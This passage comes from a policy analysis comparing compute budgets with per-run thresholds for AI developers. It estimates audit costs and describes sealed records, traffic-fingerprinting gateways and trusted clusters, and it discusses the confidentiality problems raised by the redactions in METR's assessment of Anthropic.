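Safety work is the most awkward case because, under a full budget, testing a model for dangerous capabilities leaves less compute for everything else, which gives the company a reason to test less. Casper and colleagues would exempt work whose only purpose is to reduce risks to society, but they acknowledge that developers may present ordinary improvements as safety work. Any exemption also means that someone has to sort jobs by purpose again. A small fixed allowance for safety testing might be easier to administer than an unlimited exemption.

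### A rough estimate of the extra work

The Commerce Department's figure of 333 hours per company is a starting point for comparing the two tasks. The estimate below for full accounting is based on the 71 large jobs and inference services in the example operator's invented month, multiplied by 12 to give 852 records a year. The hours for each item are assumptions, and software would collect the logs.

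| Yearly work for the example operator | Hours |
|---|---|
| Review 852 records of large jobs and inference services, at four hours each | 3,408 |
| Check a random 385 small jobs, at one hour each | 385 |
| Reconcile logs, bills and inventory twice a year, with two people for four weeks each time | 640 |
| Total | 4,433 |

Full accounting would take a little more than two full-time jobs, or about 13 times the hours in the Commerce Department's estimate. The ratio would be higher if that estimate covered only counting compute, but its 333 hours also include answering questions about safety and security. At an assumed $150 an hour, full accounting would cost about $665,000 a year, compared with $50,000 for the reports on large runs and clusters.

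Both amounts are tiny compared with the cost of the chips. At $2 per chip-hour, the operator's 876 million chip-hours are worth about $1.75 billion a year, so full accounting would add about 0.04%. Even if every item took ten times the assumed time, it would add less than half a percent. For a regulator that broadly trusts its companies, full accounting therefore looks affordable, though it looks like much more paperwork than reports on large runs.

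The estimate leaves out the cost of setting up the software. More importantly, it assumes the operator keeps honest records. A verifier who doubts them might re-run 1% of the operator's work, which would take $17.5 million of chip time, more than 26 times the cost of the paperwork. Secure logging that slowed every chip by 6%, as in the earlier example of training pauses, would cost about $105 million. A distrustful verifier would face most of these costs under a per-run threshold as well as under a budget.

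### Who would do the checking

If all 15 companies in the Commerce Department's estimate each needed 4,433 hours of outside review, the work would cost $10 million a year and occupy about 33 people, far fewer than the IAEA's 280 inspectors or the 232 in Shavit's worldwide estimate.

The export agency might still struggle to provide them. The Trump administration requested $450 million for the agency for fiscal year 2027, which has to cover all of its export control work, not only chips. $10 million would be about 2% of that. But *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* judges that even the full request would not close the gap between the agency's resources and its duties, and describes the agency's technology as outdated. Staff who can read training logs are also likely to be harder to hire than general inspectors, and AI companies would compete for them.

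The paper therefore proposes that private auditors, accredited by the agency, do much of the work. No such accreditation system exists yet. The agency would keep a list of approved auditors and give them a standard report form that software can read. Language models could review many of the documents. Government staff would then concentrate on high-risk cases.

Financial auditing is an obvious model, but auditors who depend on a company for their fees may hesitate to accuse it. The agency could reduce this risk by assigning auditors itself and repeating a few of their checks. Using private auditors would move the cost from the public budget to the companies, which can afford it more easily.

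The paper compares costs only qualitatively. It rates on-site inspections as highly effective but invasive and labour-intensive. It rates provisioning audits, the method closest to full accounting, as moderately effective, and describes them as novel and relatively invasive. Given these ratings, a regulator with little money would probably secure the list of chips first and audit their use later.

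A regulator that already had staff inside an AI company, for instance to test its models, could add compute accounting more cheaply. Those staff would already have security clearance and access to the systems, and could ask engineers about a doubtful record the same day. The saving is limited because specialists in testing models are not necessarily good at reconciling logs. The accounting would take about two full-time staff at the example operator, so the regulator might add two accountants to the team.

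### Making full accounting cheaper

A minimum usage level would exempt most customers from a cloud audit. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests auditing only customers that use more than a certain number of chip-hours a quarter. Suppose the minimum were one million chip-hours, or about 460 H100s running continuously. A 10^26 FLOP run spread over a year needs about 17.4 million chip-hours a quarter at 40% utilisation, so a customer would have to divide it among 18 providers to stay below the minimum at each.

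The same minimum leaves a larger gap in a budget. A developer could stay just under one million chip-hours a quarter at each of several providers and gain about 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP a year from each. Ten providers would add 4.6% to the example operator's total, although a data-sharing system between the providers would expose the pattern. A budget's minimum should therefore apply to a customer's combined use across all providers.

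Self-reporting with spot checks would save the most labour. An auditor could select 59 chip-hours at random and examine the job behind each, instead of reviewing all 852 large records. If false records accounted for 5% of the chip-hours, the auditor would have a 95% chance of finding at least one, provided they could recognise it. The review would then take at most 236 hours instead of 3,408, and the year's total would fall to about 1,260 hours. Choosing 59 records without regard to size would be a mistake, because it would miss a single large false record 93% of the time.

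Spot checks are useful for deterring false reports, but they give less protection against a company that needs to hide only one job. A 10^26 FLOP run takes 7.9% of the example operator's yearly chip-hours, so 59 checks would probably find it if the operator had logged it under a false description, but not if it ran on chips missing from the inventory.

Physical limits on chips can reduce the cost of re-running work to check it. If the example operator kept 70,000 of its chips in pods with restricted connections, a distrustful verifier could re-run 1% of the work on the other 30,000 for about $5.3 million, instead of $17.5 million for all 100,000. The full saving is available under a per-run threshold. It is also available under a budget on training and research, if the rules accept that the pods do only inference for customers.

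Under a budget on all compute, the verifier could count the pods as running at full speed all year, as it could with chips exempt from logging. The 70,000 H100s would then use 2.2 × 10^27 FLOP of the allowance, 2.5 times what they deliver at 40% utilisation. An operator that thought this figure too high could submit detailed records for the pods and pay for the audit.

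## Confidentiality: what each task reveals about a company

The records that an auditor needs also describe how a company does its research and how its business is doing. A developer might accept the paperwork of a compute budget and still refuse to show anyone its job logs. (Calculations in this section are original unless a source is named.)

### What the records give away

A report on one large training run reveals when the run took place and how much compute it used, but less about the model's design. By the European Commission's formula, a run of 10^26 FLOP could have trained a model with 400 billion parameters on 42 trillion tokens, or one with 800 billion parameters on 21 trillion. A rival would probably learn more from the timing, because it could guess when the next model was due and hurry its own release. A foreign state could also use the timing to plan an attempt to steal the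 model.

If chips save hashes of a model's weights, someone who bought a stolen copy of the model could use the verifier's hashes to confirm that it was genuine.

Records of all compute expose much more:

| What the records show | Report on one large run | Records of all compute | Who could profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date and size of a large run | Yes | Yes | Rivals timing a release, states planning a theft |
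| Hashes of the weights | If chips save them | If chips save them | Buyers of a stolen copy |
| Efficiency of the methods | For that run | For every kind of job | Rivals with slower methods |
| Division of compute between projects | No | Yes | Rivals deciding what to research |
| Number and size of experiments | No | Yes | Rivals, and states judging the company's progress |
| Spare capacity | No | Yes | Cloud companies negotiating prices |
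| Customer use | No | Yes | Investors, rivals setting prices |

The column for one large run applies only if the verifier broadly trusts the operator. A distrustful verifier also has to account for the operator's other chips, so enforcing a per-run threshold can reveal nearly as much about the company as enforcing a compute budget.

Even monthly subtotals can reveal sensitive information. In the example operator's hypothetical month, inference for customers used 1.56 × 10^25 FLOP. A rival that guessed the model used 100 billion parameters for each token could work out that customers had processed about 78 trillion tokens, then use the published prices to estimate revenue. An investor who saw the figure before the company's quarterly results could trade on it. The same month's records show that 12% of the chip-hours were idle, which would be useful to a cloud company planning to offer the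 operator more chips.

Individual job records reveal more about a company's research. If the company runs 500 small jobs and then one very large job with similar settings, an experiment has probably worked.

A regulator that collected such logs from every developer would also hold an archive that any developer or foreign intelligence service would want. Baker and colleagues warn that verification without enough restraint could compromise sensitive information and centralise power. One of their safeguards is to oversee only large-scale computing, but that would not be enough to verify a budget on all compute.

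### Sealed records

An operator can write a record of each job when the job ends, keep the record and send the verifier only its hash. Months later, the verifier picks some hashes and requests the records behind them. The operator can't rewrite a record in the meantime without changing its hash, and the verifier reads only the records it requests.

This works whether the verifier is checking a single declared run or every job. Suppose the example operator hid a 10^26 FLOP run in its logs under false descriptions. If the verifier chose records in proportion to their compute, opening 37 would give it a 95% chance of finding part of the run, provided it could recognise a false record. More than 99.9% of the year's 2.4 million records would stay sealed. But the verifier would mostly open records of the largest jobs, which are likely to be the most sensitive.

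Short, predictable records need extra protection. A log entry that gives a number of chips and a number of hours has a limited number of possible values, so a verifier could hash every one and look for a match. Adding a long random number to each record before hashing prevents this.

Ordinary hashes also cannot be added up, which is a problem when the verifier needs to check a budget's total. Pedersen commitments, a kind of sealed record that can be added up, would let the verifier check that the entries sum to the declared total without reading any of them. They would not show that the entries were true, so the verifier would still have to open a sample.

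### Fingerprinting a data centre's traffic

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, applies sealed records to everything that enters or leaves a data centre. All traffic would pass through a "Secure Gateway Device", which works as follows:

1. A gateway removes the encryption that protected a message on the internet, so that the device normally receives readable data.
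2. The device overwrites the parts of each data packet that could carry a hidden message, such as connection numbers that the sender can choose freely. It uses random numbers that the operator's and the verifier's equipment generate together.
3. The device holds the packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, since the gaps between packets could also carry a message.
4. It hashes the contents and sends the verifier only the hashes. The operator stores the contents.
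5. When the verifier challenges a hash, the operator sends the matching prompts and answers to a guarded facility. The facility re-runs the work and checks that it produces the same hash.

Neither side has to trust the other's processors, because splitters in the optical fibres give each side a copy of the traffic. The operator can confirm that only hashes reach the verifier, and the verifier can confirm that the operator has not altered them.

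The verifier might still learn something from the hashes. Chatbots often send an answer one token at a time, and a model's vocabulary has only about 200,000 tokens, so a verifier could hash them all and read the answer from the matches. The paper recommends sending at least ten tokens together or hashing many packets as one. The number of hashes also rises and falls with the traffic, so it would show how busy customers kept the data centre unless the device sent hashes at a constant rate.

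Nobody has built the device. A software simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, but the paper estimates that a cluster of 100,000 chips could send out about 40 gigabytes a second, more than 8,000 times as much. Speed is probably not the main obstacle, because stock exchanges already record traffic on very fast links, and a full system would use many devices in parallel. The paper estimates that a small team of engineers would need a few months to build a demonstration.

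The overhead looks modest. Holding packets back would add between 10 and 100 milliseconds of delay. Storing a year of outgoing traffic from 100,000 chips would take about 1,260 petabytes, or €22.5 million of hard drives, which is under 1% of the cost of such a data centre by the paper's estimate. The storage figure is deliberately high because it assumes that every token travels in its own wrapper of about 200 characters. It excludes the cost of the facility that re-runs the work.

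Under either rule, the greater weakness is that the device records traffic rather than computing, so a secret training run could take place inside the cluster while hardly anything passed through the gateway. The design tries to stop the results from leaving, but does not fully succeed. Re-running a job does not reproduce its output exactly, so the facility has to tolerate small differences, in which an operator could hide about 0.1 bits per token. In the worst case, an operator could smuggle a one-terabyte model out of a 200,000-chip cluster in under three days. Exactly repeatable inference would prevent most of this leakage, and the paper reports that DeepSeek has released software for it that supposedly reduces speed only slightly.

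The device could support a ban on large runs by making a secretly trained model harder to take out and use. It would help less with enforcing a compute budget, because the verifier would still need to measure the work inside separately.

### Checking the work without reading it

A sealed record can be opened without showing it to an inspector. Baker and colleagues propose small "trusted clusters" that both sides can physically guard. Each cluster would take in the operator's code and data, re-run part of the work, and output only an agreed result.

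Checking work by rerunning it on a separate cluster is easiest for one declared training run, because the cluster needs one set of software and a few segments of the training transcript. The cluster can also check all jobs by rerunning a sample of them, but then it must be able to run everything the operator runs, from video generation to old research code. It also adds another site where parts of unreleased models are held and could be stolen.

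The result that leaves the cluster can be a yes or no. Under a per-run threshold, it shows whether the run used less than the permitted amount, and under a budget, whether all jobs together stayed within the limit. The verifier can't learn from a yes under the budget how many runs there were or what they were for, so in this case the budget arguably reveals less about the company than the threshold does.

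A verifier could undo this by repeating the question with different limits. Ten yes-or-no answers would be enough to work out the operator's total to within a thousandth of the starting range, so the two sides would have to agree on the questions beforehand. Disputes also threaten confidentiality. One of Baker and colleagues' remedies for a doubtful finding is to let the tests reveal more than a yes or no, which could expose an honest operator's information just because its records were untidy.

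Chips can provide some protection themselves. Secure boot prevents a chip from starting with unapproved software. Confidential Computing shields a job's data from the rest of the machine and lets the chip sign a statement about the software it is running. Some versions of these features are already common, and with further development they could produce records for one run or for every job without exposing the data.

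Baker and colleagues think that chip features offer the clearest view of how chips are used, but also list severe security problems, such as suppliers that the verifier does not trust. A US regulator might accept a statement signed by an Nvidia chip, but a Chinese inspector in a US data centre would have less reason to. Owners also cannot patch flaws introduced by tampering with a chip's design or manufacture. The traffic-fingerprinting paper cites a 2026 survey which concluded that no single technique gives enough assurance against a capable adversary who tampers in this way.

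Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every difficulty they identified, but they expect that operators can get around both chip features and external devices until research advances substantially. For now, confidentiality would depend mostly on contracts, security clearances and auditors' discretion.

### Customers' prompts

Checking that declared inference really happened can expose customers' secrets, which the operator, unlike with its own, has no right to risk. The verifier has to re-run some of the inference, so the operator must keep the prompts. Some AI companies promise business customers not to keep prompts, and a hospital or law firm may have chosen its provider for that reason.

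The operator could afford the storage. If it kept only the tokens, at four bytes each, instead of the full wrappers in the traffic-fingerprinting estimate, a year of answers from 100,000 chips would fill about 25 petabytes. The drives would cost about €450,000, or roughly 0.03% of the value of the example operator's yearly chip time. If prompts were twenty times as long as answers, storing both would still cost less than €10 million.

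The operator could delete prompts sooner if the verifier made its challenges within, for example, a week. The operator would then store less data at any moment but would still break a promise to store nothing.

Exempting small customers, or those with no-retention contracts, would protect them completely, but the operator could then present undeclared work as exempt inference. For the example operator, exempting a tenth of inference would leave about 26 million chip-hours of work a year that nobody could re-run. At 40% utilisation, that is 3.7 × 10^25 FLOP, more than a third of a 10^26 run. Exempting 27% would leave enough for the whole run.

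A budget on all compute handles the exemption better, because the verifier needs to know only the amount of exempt work. It could assume the exempt chips ran at 40% utilisation without seeing any prompts. If they really ran at 20%, exempting a tenth of inference would overstate the operator's use by about 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP a year, or 1.5% of what its fleet delivers at 40% utilisation. A distrustful verifier with a per-run threshold can't rely on an overestimate, because it has to know that the exempt chips were not training. It could check this with power sensors or restricted connections instead of prompts, but those methods have their own weaknesses.

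### The redactions at Anthropic

Anthropic opened internal records to METR, a California nonprofit that evaluates AI models, for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes how Anthropic gave METR internal training metrics, test scores for unreleased models and time with researchers from 12 August to 29 October, though it could refuse individual requests. METR's list of the data, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, includes "training compute in each domain".

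METR could publish its main conclusions, including that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

METR's summary of the redactions does not single out compute figures. METR did publish a finding that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of what might slow research down, and a shortage of compute is an obvious candidate.

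The company's reason is credible, because information about which inputs limit research would help a rival decide where to spend its money. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. METR did not endorse this argument. According to Brinsa, METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

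The arrangement did let an outsider correct a public statement without publishing the private data. Anthropic said in its public risk report in August that AI was not yet speeding up its research by a factor of two. It also supplied a private version for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure was plausibly higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

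An auditor of a compute budget could work in the same way, seeing the logs and publishing only whether the total was within the limit. A domestic regulator might accept that from an evaluator it trusted. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR takes no payment for its work, although AI companies have given it access and free use of their models. A rival government would probably still want its own people present at the audit. METR relied on records and interviews that Anthropic had agreed to provide, so its experience is little guide to whether an auditor could find compute that a company wants to hide.

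Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of how the company allocates its compute. So a breakdown evidently exists, even though the company plans its compute as a total. Anthropic also thought a summary was safe to publish, which weakens any claim that showing one to a regulator would do serious harm.

### Totals and the detail beneath them

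Supporters of a compute budget can reply that it requires a company to disclose only a total, which doesn't reveal which experiments worked. Outsiders already estimate totals from chip sales and financial documents.

The reply is partly right, but a FLOP total combined with a chip count reveals average utilisation. If the example operator reported 1.26 × 10^27 FLOP for a year, anyone who knew it had 100,000 H100s could work out that it ran them at 40% utilisation. A budget in chip-hours would not reveal this.

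A total for research is more sensitive. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which progress in AI software is proportional to:

(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Labour here includes work by AI. Under this formula, a company that doubled its research compute and changed nothing else would progress 37% faster. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration at Anthropic to AI. Tadepalli argues that AI's share falls below half after allowing for growth in research compute. This does not contradict METR's finding about training compute, because research compute also includes the compute used for experiments. The model is a simplification, but if it is roughly right, a rival or a foreign government could estimate a company's pace from one figure a year. The regulator would have to keep that figure confidential.

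The stronger objection is that nobody can check a total without seeing some of the detail behind it. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* rates compute provisioning audits "relatively invasive", which it defines as limited or remote access to a company's facilities or systems without continuing access to proprietary operational data. That rating fits a cloud provider adding up each customer's use and reporting it twice a year. An auditor who read a developer's own job logs would be closer to the paper's highest rating, "invasive", which covers sensitive information about a company's operations. The paper rates signal-delay checks on a chip's location as not invasive, so a company reveals much less by proving where its chips are than by proving how it used them.

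How much a company must reveal depends on what the budget covers. If it covers all compute, a job record needs only a random job number, the chip type, the hours and the utilisation. The operator can leave out the project's name and purpose, and the auditor would examine the work only for sampled jobs. If the budget covers research alone, the operator must disclose the purpose of every job, which is what rivals would most like to know, because the auditor has to decide which jobs count.
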